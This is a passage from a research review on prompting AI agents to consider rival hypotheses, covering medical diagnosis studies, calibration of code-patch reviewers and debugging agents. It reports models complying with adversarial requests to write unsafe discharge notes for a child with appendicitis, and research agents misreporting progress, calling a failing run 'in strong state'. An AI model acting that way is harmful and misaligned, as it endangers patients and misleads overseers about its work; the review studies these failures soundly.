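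Reflection changed 70 diagnoses, 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. It made roughly a fifth of the right first diagnoses wrong and corrected roughly a seventh of the wrong ones. At these rates, by the break-even rule for revising answers, reflection would have helped only students who started below about 40% accuracy, and these students started at 47%.

Confidence hardly changed in either reflection group. Lambe and colleagues had wondered whether asking students for six alternatives would make them more confident in their first diagnosis, as asking for ten had done in the hindsight experiments. It didn't, but the test was weak because students asked for six alternatives wrote only three on average, while those asked for two wrote 1.9.

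### Teaching doctors to spot their own biases

A cheaper approach is to teach doctors about biases and trust them to watch for their own. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) gave 145 medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases, with practice cases. Another 46 students had no seminar. The seminar covered search satisficing, in which a doctor stops looking after finding one diagnosis and misses a second, and availability bias, in which a doctor chooses a common diagnosis that comes easily to mind over a rarer one that is correct.

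In an exam at the end of the four-week rotation, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis in cases that had one. In cases with an uncommon cause, 45% of each group found it. In two cases with no second diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named one anyway. Both groups reported second diagnoses at least as often when there was none, which suggests that many were guessing. The researchers assigned whole teaching groups instead of individual students, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

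People may forget a seminar within three weeks, but a reminder at the moment of diagnosis may not work either. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of such a reminder, built around the word "SLOW". According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, the reminder made no difference to accuracy. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits.

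This fits the older finding that telling people to be fair reduced bias less than having them consider the opposite. It suggests that telling an agent to "avoid anchoring and premature closure" is a poor substitute for asking it which findings support or count against each rival diagnosis.

### Models that answer when they should hold back

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested models on 500 questions based on American licensing exams (MedQA) and 490 from African medical schools (AfriMed-QA). To measure premature closure, they removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set. Both of their prompts let the model decline to answer. The safety prompt added that the model must decline unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, because "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess."

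They also tested open-ended questions, using 861 realistic health conversations from HealthBench, which come with marking criteria written by doctors. Another 191 adversarial queries came from doctors who had tried to provoke unsafe answers. For these conversations, the safety prompt told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to say when it lacked the information to give safe advice.

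The table shows how often each model gave an answer or advice when it should have held back. Each arrow goes from the rate with the ordinary prompt to the rate with the safety prompt.

| Questions | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA, answer removed | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 64% → 42% | 81% → 65% | 55% → 48% |
| AfriMed-QA, answer removed | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 68% → 47% | 82% → 66% | 53% → 45% |
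| HealthBench | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 21% → 16% | 25% → 19% | 34% → 28% |
| Adversarial | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 74% → 54% | 59% → 51% | 77% → 62% |

With the safety prompt, the models answered fewer of the exam questions that no longer had a right answer, with the average rate falling from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also lost accuracy on the questions that still had a right answer. The other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on those questions.

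Those four gave about 18 fewer answers per 100 unanswerable questions, but only about one fewer right answer per 100 answerable ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the change is a net benefit whenever more than about 5% of questions are unanswerable. Half of the test's questions were unanswerable, which is probably a far larger share than in a medical exam or a clinic.

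However, this safety prompt asked the models to abstain, admit uncertainty or send the patient for care, not to propose rival diagnoses. It told them to require more confidence before acting (a higher action threshold), whereas a counter-hypothesis prompt is meant to correct the confidence itself. The study is a useful comparison for counter-hypothesis prompts but does not test them. A direct test would be easy to add by requiring the model, before it chooses, to name the best diagnosis not among the options, which is the rival it needs to consider when the right answer is missing.

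On the open-ended questions, the average fell from 30% to 23%. The models did worst when information was missing and nothing in the question sounded dangerous. With the ordinary prompt, they answered 73% to 96% of those questions without asking for more. When information was missing but the question showed signs of urgency, they were not cautious enough in 5% to 36% of cases. The safety prompt didn't make them more cautious when a question contained enough information. They asked for clarification or referred the patient onward in about 3.5% of those cases with either prompt.

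On the adversarial queries, the average rate of unsafe guidance fell from 78% to 65%, and every model still gave unsafe guidance more than half the time. One query described a five-year-old with textbook signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 complied under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Asking for a counter-hypothesis would have done little in those cases, because the model had already identified the right diagnosis and still took the wrong action.

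Language models scored the open-ended answers. The main judge was GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested, though a second judge mostly agreed with it.

### Weak differentials and too few tests

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) introduces OncoRounds, a benchmark of 20 invented blood-cancer cases. The model can ask for tests, whereas in an exam it can only answer or decline. Each case has three rounds, from the first appointment to the final treatment plan. In each round, the model requests one piece of information at a time until it decides to commit to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment.

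Across 32 models, the average score was 66.6% for the diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for the alternatives. Every model scored lowest on the alternatives. A model could list ten alternatives without a penalty and only the best matches counted, so the low score means that the models often left out alternatives that the specialists considered important. Braitsch and colleagues caution that this score is less reliable than the other two because experts disagree more about the alternatives than about the main diagnosis.

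The models' written reasoning scored much better. Claude Opus 4.6 used a clinical reasoning rubric to grade the reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full, and it rated 91% of the records high quality. The records earned 89% of the available marks for the breadth and order of the differential. A list of rival diagnoses can therefore look thorough and still lack the ones that matter. Checking only whether an agent followed a counter-hypothesis prompt will not reveal these omissions.

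The models also ordered too few tests. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Some asked for just one or two items before committing. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher overall (correlation 0.69), although this may be because more capable models do better at both.

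Braitsch and colleagues connect the two weaknesses, arguing that a model that settles on one type of leukaemia without considering another will not request the test that distinguishes them. This is plausible, and it is the main reason to expect a counter-hypothesis prompt to help in medicine. But they gave every model the same instructions, so they did not test whether asking for a better differential diagnosis leads to better choices of tests.

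Their evidence that models cling to early diagnoses is less clear. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round. But 51% of the 307 diagnoses that started out right had also lost marks by then. The last round required an exact genetic subtype, so a model could keep the right disease and still score lower. The grader found reasoning errors such as premature closure and anchoring in fewer than 9% of the written records. The sharp fall in test requests is better evidence of premature closure than either of these results.

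Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), six models interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions each. Their prompt included an instruction not to stop at one diagnosis, but none of them identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. When patients had two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 found the one whose symptoms came up first about twice as often as it found the other.

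When the researchers made GPT-5.6 keep going until it had asked 20 questions, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. Better questions would help, because a simple decision tree's questions each yielded more information. But they would not fully solve the problem, because GPT-5.6 still missed conditions when it had the whole patient record, from which a conventional statistical classifier could identify most pairs of conditions.

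Kesmen and colleagues suggest that a model may drop the second condition because it treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive and counts evidence for one as evidence against the other. A counter-hypothesis prompt could encourage that mistake. Asking for alternatives that are incompatible with the leading diagnosis makes sense when there is one cause, but when a patient may have two conditions, the agent also needs to ask what else could be true at the same time.

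### Giving one role the job of disagreeing

Some diagnostic systems assign the search for rival diagnoses to a separate role. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities. Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, and Dr. Checklist checks for consistency.

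The researchers turned 304 difficult published cases into step-by-step encounters. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. These are the results with OpenAI's o3 model, which is now well behind the best:

| Set-up | Share right | Average cost per patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 with a basic prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
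| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel cut spending by 40%, but its 3.3-point accuracy gain was not statistically significant. The accuracy gains were significant with most weaker models. So the panel changed the model's actions, especially which tests it ordered.

Dr. Challenger's contribution is much harder to determine. The researchers compared versions of the panel with different budgets, access to tests and numbers of panels, but they didn't vary whether the challenger took part. The basic prompt didn't ask for a differential, so any of the five roles, or simply a more detailed prompt, could explain the improvement. After reading cases in which the panel and plain o3 disagreed, the researchers report that the panel often looked for evidence against its diagnosis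 and changed course, which they credit to both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger.

In the main example, a hospital patient withdrawing from alcohol had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of poisoning in the first round. The panel then asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed it with a test, spending $795. The correct explanation came up before the panel had a leading diagnosis to challenge, which is a point in favour of asking for a list of possible diagnoses at the start.

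Rerunning the same cases without Dr. Challenger would show whether the role matters. A second comparison could replace Dr. Challenger with a neutral reviewer who writes as much but isn't told to disagree. These tests would also need patients with minor complaints or nothing wrong, because the published cases were all serious and can't show how often the panel would find disease in healthy people. The panel commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold, but the study measured accuracy and cost, not whether that certainty was justified.

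*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger effect. The researchers collected 16 cases in which a misleading first impression had led doctors to the wrong diagnosis. One copy of GPT-4 Turbo played a junior doctor and gave a first diagnosis. A second copy acted as devil's advocate, pointing out inconsistencies and arguing for alternatives, and the first then reconsidered. The researchers ran each case five times with each of three teams.

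| Team | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis in the final top two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior doctor, devil's advocate, recorder | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| The same, plus a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| The same, plus a senior doctor who discusses biases | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |

The study can't establish that a devil's advocate can partly correct such biases, because all three teams had one and only the specialist and the senior doctor varied. Braitsch and colleagues nevertheless cite the rise from 0% to 76% as evidence that it can. The difference between 51 and 61 could easily be chance, especially since each case appears five times.

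The starting point of 0% also exaggerates the gain. The researchers told the junior doctor to make swift assumptions and be open to feedback, so the first diagnosis was not GPT-4's best attempt. They then allowed two guesses instead of one for the final score. Three human doctors given the same case descriptions got 27% right with their first choice and 48% when their alternatives also counted, so extra guesses alone can raise a score considerably.

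The study's most important limitation is that every first diagnosis was wrong, so reconsidering could only help. Without ordinary cases in which the first impression is right, the researchers could not measure how often the devil's advocate talks the junior doctor out of a correct diagnosis. They also measured only accuracy, not confidence, and the teams could not order tests.

One way to limit that damage is to challenge only the doubtful diagnoses. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) does this by prompting a model to debate each ambiguous diagnosis for two rounds, playing both an "Angel" that defends it and a "Devil" that attacks it. The model then judges whether to keep, discard or change the diagnosis. The Devil may offer other explanations, but its instructions focus on whether a finding is important enough to count as a diagnosis. The debate could therefore remove false alarms without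 producing a better explanation. Overconfidence can also keep a wrong diagnosis out of the debate, because the system debates only the diagnoses it considers ambiguous.

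## Software: judging a patch and finding the cause of a fault

The devil's-advocate trial in medicine included only wrong first diagnoses, so it could not test whether objections also undermine correct ones. Software allows a fairer trial because tests can establish whether a patch works, so researchers can compare how much a reviewer doubts good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues made that comparison for a prompt that tells the reviewer to look for faults before giving a probability.

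### Reviewers told to look for bugs

GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real codebases that take 107 lines in four files on average. They succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks, respectively. All three models are now behind the best ones.

Another copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code and its history but not the test results. One prompt asked for the estimate before any work started. Another asked for an ordinary review of the finished patch. The bug-hunting prompt told the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the probability of success.

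| Model | Prompt | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the work | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Ordinary review | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Bug-hunting review | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the work | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ordinary review | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
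| Gemini 3 Pro | Bug-hunting review | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the work | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary review | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Bug-hunting review | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Compared with an ordinary review, bug-hunting lowered overconfidence, ECE and the Brier score for all three models. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of success, while bug hunters did so for 45%.

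In one task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, the patch added one line so that searches would fetch a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw that the line matched the ones around it and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug hunter read further and found that the output function would drop the identifier even if the search fetched it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. The bug hunter's objection rested on a fact in the code that the ordinary reviewer had missed, unlike the self-criticism without tools that made many models worse.

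In the paper's opening example, however, the bug hunter gave a patch for a login service an 85% chance of success, and the patch failed. It added a missing method. The other estimates were 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% from the ordinary reviewer. The bug hunter listed objections, as instructed, but dismissed them because its "minor concerns don't affect the main use case".

Bug-hunting reviews also took more work, averaging 23.4 steps and $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary reviews. The study did not test two ordinary reviews per patch, which would have cost about $0.46 and made a reasonable control. The gain may therefore come partly from reading more code, not only from looking for faults.

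### How much of the gain was a uniform shift

To find out whether the prompt lowered confidence more where it should, Kaddour and colleagues compared the two reviewers' ratings of each patch. They averaged the fall separately for passing and failing patches, which gives the second and third columns below. The last two columns come from the published Brier scores, which split into two parts:

Brier score = overconfidence² + variance of (stated probability − outcome)

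Subtracting the same number from every rating changes only the first part. (This ignores ratings that would drop below zero.)

| Model | Fall on passing patches | Fall on failing patches | Fall in Brier score | Part due to lower overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

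GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by almost the same amount for passing and failing patches, and its AUROC fell slightly. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for failing patches, and their AUROC rose by 0.06 and 0.09, respectively. A useful prompt should have this effect, but the difference in confidence loss between passing and failing patches was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Only 22 of Gemini's patches passed, so its figure for passing patches is especially uncertain.

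Even for Gemini, the improvement in the Brier score came entirely from the lower average rating. Its ratings moved in the right direction on failing patches, but they also became more scattered. Only Claude's score improved noticeably beyond the effect of the change in average rating, by about 0.02.

Simply subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its ordinary ratings would have given Brier scores of about 0.25, 0.35 and 0.24, all lower (better) than the bug hunters' scores. Giving every patch the model's true success rate, without looking at the patch, would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, and none of the three prompts beat that.

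Kaddour and colleagues tried a similar correction on GPT-5.2-Codex. Applying Platt scaling to its ordinary ratings lowered ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. They do not report how they fitted the scaling or whether they tested it on separate patches. If they used the same 100 patches for both, a very low ECE is almost guaranteed, because the fitting makes the average rating match the share of patches that passed. With an AUROC of only 0.58, most of the corrected ratings would also be close to 35%, giving little information about any particular patch.

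The case for correcting the numbers doesn't depend on that 0.01, though. A team that checked 50 patches could estimate the model's success rate with a typical error of about seven percentage points, much less than the 26 points by which the GPT-5.2-Codex bug hunter was still overconfident. The correction also matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to make decisions. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that, on one benchmark, Platt scaling changed agents' AUROC by only about 0.3 standard errors but changed a score that rewards accurate probabilities by about 43.

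Neither a constant nor Platt scaling can find the missing identifier in OpenLibrary. A team could use bug-hunting to produce specific objections for a person or a test to check, and base the probability on the model's past record.

### What accepting the rated patches would have achieved

Nobody in this study accepted or rejected patches based on the ratings, but the published figures put a limit on how well that could have worked. Across the three models, 84 patches passed and 216 failed. A team that accepted every patch rated at 70% or more would accept about 156 of the failing patches with ordinary reviews and about 97 with bug-hunting.

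The prompt would therefore prevent roughly 60 bad acceptances. If the average costs apply to all three models, preventing each one would cost about $1.50 in extra reviewing, which is cheap if a bad patch could take down a service. But even if the bug hunters also rated all 84 good patches above 70%, the team would still accept more bad patches than good ones. If the harm from a bad patch equals the benefit from a good one, the team would do better to accept nothing. It would need a higher cut-off, corrected ratings or a real test.

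Asking a different model to review the patch is not a reliable alternative. In a smaller comparison with 25 patches per condition, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. Gemini's higher estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex's patches may be partly reasonable, since GPT-5.2-Codex succeeds more often, but 91% is far above GPT-5.2-Codex's actual success rate.

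### Doubt before and during the work

Seeing a finished patch may make a reviewer overlook a good objection. In a task for the web browser qutebrowser, the model that read only the task gave a 45% chance of success. The main risk it listed was not knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser builds on. The reviewer who saw the patch found its logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

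On average, estimates made before the work also had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews for all three models, despite using less information. The differences were well within what chance could produce, but they are a reason to try asking for counter-hypotheses before the patch exists and having the reviewer check the patch against that list. Kaddour and colleagues didn't test this, but they tried taking the lower of the two estimates for each task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered ECE to 0.32, nearly as low as bug-hunting did, without asking the model to look for faults. For Gemini, it barely helped (ECE 0.65).

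Doubt in the middle of a task was much less useful. When a model had done a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps, another copy read the work so far and judged whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Between the first and last checks, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. But confidence in runs that would succeed stayed within about five points of confidence in runs that would fail. Claude's confidence fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points).

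These doubtful estimates were very well calibrated by the study's standards, but they barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones. GPT-5.2-Codex had an ECE of 0.19 at the last check, and Claude had the same ECE at the halfway mark, both better than the same models' bug-hunting results. Their AUROCs at those points were 0.53 and 0.52, respectively, where 0.5 is chance. If Claude had stopped every run rated below 50% at the last check, it would have abandoned most of its successful runs.

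Barkan and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern when agents judged their own work in progress. Ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set than SWE-bench Pro, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

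The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a task because their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they would solve. It later fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly climbed on tasks they would fail. After submitting, the models estimated whether their edits had resolved the issue, and several Sonnet models then separated successes from failures significantly better. Because that question did not ask them to look for bugs, a plain second question at the end would be a useful control for a bug-hunting prompt.

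The contrast may come from differences in the models, the tasks or the role of the judge. Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy to look for signs of trouble, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent only for a number. Looking for signs of trouble could lower confidence in almost any unfinished work, since half-finished code usually has visible problems.

### Whether better estimates lead to better choices of task

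A better estimate is most valuable when an agent can still turn the task down, as in the contract experiment. With half of the contracts solvable and $1 at stake on each, profit depends on a, the share of the solvable contracts that a model accepts, and b, the share of the others that it accepts:

average profit per contract = (a − b)/2

A model that always chooses correctly earns 50 cents per contract. A hypothetical model that accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the others would earn 15 cents.

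Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective with experience. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the right share, and its profits had risen. Its AUROC had not improved, and its stated chance of success had fallen only modestly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or estimates after similar experience, and its profit stayed near zero.

Barkan and colleagues explain the large change in Sonnet's decisions by risk aversion. The models behaved as if they had a fairly consistent confidence cut-off that was higher than the payoffs justified. When many estimates lie just above the cut-off, lowering them by a few points can change many decisions. So a counter-hypothesis prompt that moves stated confidence only slightly could still greatly change what an agent attempts. The change is good only if b falls more than a.

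The contract experiment does not show that such a prompt would achieve this, because its models also had real evidence about their ability. They learned whether each accepted contract had succeeded, and the instructions told them that a past failure on one meant they had been overconfident. A warning alone seems less effective. In a separate test with 1,140 programming tasks, every model overestimated its success, even though the prompt said that failure would be a very costly mistake and asked the models to consider their chances very carefully.

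Adding one condition to the experiment would test the idea directly. Before each decision, the model would name the most likely way its code could fail. Researchers could then count a and b separately to see whether the model turned down the right contracts.

### When developers get a list of possible causes

Judgments of a patch are easier to score than diagnoses of a fault, but diagnosis is closer to the original idea of a counter-hypothesis. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) studied how people diagnose faults. Twenty developers each debugged three small web programs taken from Stack Overflow. They wrote down their hypotheses first from the program's behaviour, then after reading the code, and finally while editing and running it.

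Depending on the task, a developer worked without help, saw two suspect places in the code, or saw two possible causes with instructions for testing each. In every pair, the first suggestion was wrong and the second was right.

| Help | Faults fixed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two places in the code | 13 of 20 |
| Two possible causes | 16 of 20 |

In Alaboudi and LaToza's study, the success rate was 55% for developers without possible causes of the fault and 80% for those with them, about one and a half times as high. Alaboudi and LaToza describe the second group as six times more likely to succeed, but this figure is an odds ratio (6.24), adjusted for experience, knowledge and the task. The adjusted effect was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but its size is very uncertain because there were only 20 sessions per condition.

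The developers who worked without help also had to write hypotheses at every stage, so their results show how much a request for hypotheses achieves by itself. They reported a median of two per fault. Only 3 of their first 27 hypotheses were right, and even after they ran the code, only 15 of 38 were. A request therefore often produced a list that lacked the true cause, while the supplied pair always contained it. Multiple-choice options gave language models the same advantage.

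A case from the preliminary study shows how the missing hypothesis can help. A programmer streaming his work online spent about 20 minutes testing ideas from Stack Overflow, including typing errors and a different compiler. Two viewers suggested that he had not linked a library correctly. He searched for how to link it and fixed the fault.

Knowing the cause did not always lead to a repair. In 6 of the 20 sessions that ended in failure, the developer had the right hypothesis by the second stage. One developer understood that a command returned a list instead of a single item, but changed an unrelated part of the program.

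### Hypotheses and experiments

Published debugging advice has long included stating a hypothesis. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller advises developers to keep a log of each hypothesis, what it predicts, the experiment that tests it, the observation and the conclusion. Kang, Yoo and colleagues turned this advice into a prompt in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023). Their system, AutoSD, had ChatGPT propose a hypothesis about the cause and an experiment to test it, ran the experiment in a debugger and showed the model the result. The model then accepted or rejected the hypothesis and could try again, up to three times.

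The method did not produce more repairs overall than asking the same model for a fix directly:

| Set of faults | Direct request, correct repairs | AutoSD, correct repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 small Python faults | 177 | 187 |
| Defects4J 1.2 (Java) | 87 | 76 |
| Defects4J 2.0 (Java) | 110 | 113 |

The totals are 374 and 376. The model was an early ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current agent would do. The procedure also had the model investigate one hypothesis after another rather than several rivals at once.

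A more lasting result is that AutoSD's confidence was a better guide to whether its fixes worked when it had seen real debugger output. AutoSD could state that it had finished debugging, which served as a sign of confidence in its fix. With real output, fixes with that sign were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests than fixes without it. When Kang and colleagues had the model imagine the debugger's output instead, fixes with the sign were 11 points less likely to pass, and the share of all attempts that passed fell from 73% to 63%.

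In both versions, the model wrote a hypothesis, a prediction and a conclusion, so the records could look equally scientific. But its confidence was informative only when it had real observations. An agent that imagines a test's result can become more confident for the wrong reasons.

*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026), however, criticises running one debugger command at a time because each call to the model returns only a fragment of the program's state. It recommends tools that give the agent a fuller summary. Under the action-threshold calculation, tests that take less time or computation widen the range of probabilities at which testing is better than acting at once.

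### Agents that argue for and against each suspect

*FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to compare a debugging agent with and without a request for arguments on both sides. The agent looks for faults in the code that describes computer chips. When a checking program finds that a design can break one of its rules, it records the signals that led to the violation. For each signal, the agent must give at least two arguments that the behaviour is suspicious and two that it isn't. It then develops several competing hypotheses, looks for evidence on each, ranks them and proposes fixes.

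The researchers tested the system on 38 faults using OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model. They also ran a version that asked only for suspicious behaviour, without arguments on the other side.

| Measure | Suspicions only | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fix works | 24 of 38 | 27 of 38 |
| One of the first five fixes works | 33 of 38 | 33 of 38 |
| Quality of the best hypothesis | 0.953 | 0.956 |
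| Agreement of the ranking with the truth | 0.634 | 0.708 |

Arguing both sides did not help the agent find better explanations or more working fixes. It may have helped the agent put a working fix first, which matters if the agent applies the first fix without asking. But the difference was only three faults, which could easily be chance.

One example suggests how the prompt could help. A circuit that adds up numbers had a signal to show it was ready for new data. The code had the condition backwards, so the signal switched off just when data arrived. With the ordinary prompt, the model checked that the signal's value matched the code and found no bug. When asked for arguments on both sides, it noticed that a ready signal should be on when data arrives, and identified the signal as the likely cause. Like testing 8, 10, 12 in Wason's puzzle, the first check could not have exposed the mistake,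 because it compared the signal with the faulty code that produced it.

FVDebug's final report on this circuit assigned 48.5% to a general problem in the control logic and 46.9% to the wrong condition that actually caused the fault, but it gave its fix 90% confidence. That could be reasonable, because both hypotheses involve the ready signal and the same repair might fix either problem. An agent doesn't always need to decide between rival hypotheses before it acts, but it needs to know whether they call for different actions.

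Removing the stage that develops competing hypotheses hurt performance more. The quality of the best hypothesis fell from 0.956 to 0.795, and the rate at which the first fix worked fell from 71.1% to 64.3%. No whole number of cases out of 38 gives 64.3%, but 18 out of 28 does, so that version may have run on fewer faults. The same stage also searches the signals for evidence, so this result can't show how much the agent gained from comparing rival hypotheses.

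### Whether several hypotheses are really different

Other recent systems also ask for explicit hypotheses, but few evaluations isolate the effect of asking. According to *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), *RepairAgent* states and revises its hypotheses while it reads code, runs tests and tries fixes. It repaired 164 faults in Defects4J, including 39 that earlier methods had not fixed. Its tools, tests and repeated attempts could account for much of that success.

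*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits, so the system has several analysts work in separate sessions with different methods. Each analyst must record what its hypothesis predicts and the evidence against it. The system ranks a cause higher if more than one analyst reaches it independently.

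Separate sessions keep one analyst's early guess from influencing the others. A single agent that lists rival hypotheses can't avoid that influence. But agreement between analysts is weaker evidence when they use the same underlying model, because they may share its mistakes. Checking the predictions is a better safeguard than relying on agreement.

Counting hypotheses is a poor way to judge whether an agent has considered alternatives, because an agent can list two in a sentence without investigating either. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose cloud services, marks an agent as committing too early if it lists fewer than two reasonable alternatives and goes straight to a definite cause. It also marks agents that plan to check several machines and then check only one, which seems a more useful sign.

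Agents can sometimes try a repair before confirming the cause of a fault. *DebugHarness* (2026) lets an agent leave the debugger with a hypothesis it has not fully verified, write a patch and use the patch's test results to revise the hypothesis. A wrong patch in a sandbox is just another experiment, but acting the same way on a live system could wipe a healthy cache.

### Agents that keep tuning a broken method

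In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) studied much longer tasks. They removed the new method from five recent machine-learning papers and asked agents to invent and test one that would beat the earlier methods. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. The researchers also read the records of more than 35 runs and found that agents often committed to an approach early and treated later steps as confirmation of it.

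In one run, the agent was training a simulated robot. After changing the code, it predicted that the results "should improve substantially", but they stayed near zero. Later it wrote that the system was "in strong state". Its average score at that point was about 17, while the existing method scored 3,395.

The fault was in this agent's implementation, not its idea. The researchers had given it a short description of the method that worked in the original paper, and its plan showed that it understood the description. The method was supposed to generate artificial training examples, but the store for those examples was empty at every checkpoint. The agent might have found the empty store if it had been asked what else could explain the low score, and what the logs would show if each explanation were true. Asking it for other research ideas would not have revealed the problem.

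In another run, an agent using Claude Code noticed that its training log had not changed since 12:57. Starting almost eight hours later, it checked the log six times over an hour and a half and found the same size and timestamp each time. The agent suggested that the computer was holding back the output and kept waiting, but training had crashed. Its alternative explanation for the unchanged log let it keep believing that the run was going well.

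A third agent made the opposite judgement. It launched three training jobs at once, took their empty logs to mean they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. A general instruction to be more doubtful might have made the waiting agent investigate, but it could also have made this one cancel sooner. Both agents needed to test whether their jobs were making progress, for example by checking for new results.

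Asking for more ideas may not produce real alternatives. In over 20 runs on one task, every method the agents proposed combined the same two ingredients, often under a new name. The agents rarely searched the literature for other approaches, though their instructions strongly encouraged it. Someone prompting for rival methods would have to ask how they differ and what result would favour one over another.

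These transcripts show that the failures occur but not how often, because Garikaparthi and colleagues did not publish a rate for each kind. They also did not try a counter-hypothesis prompt. In the one run that beat the original paper's method, the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work.

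## Planning and acting in simulated environments

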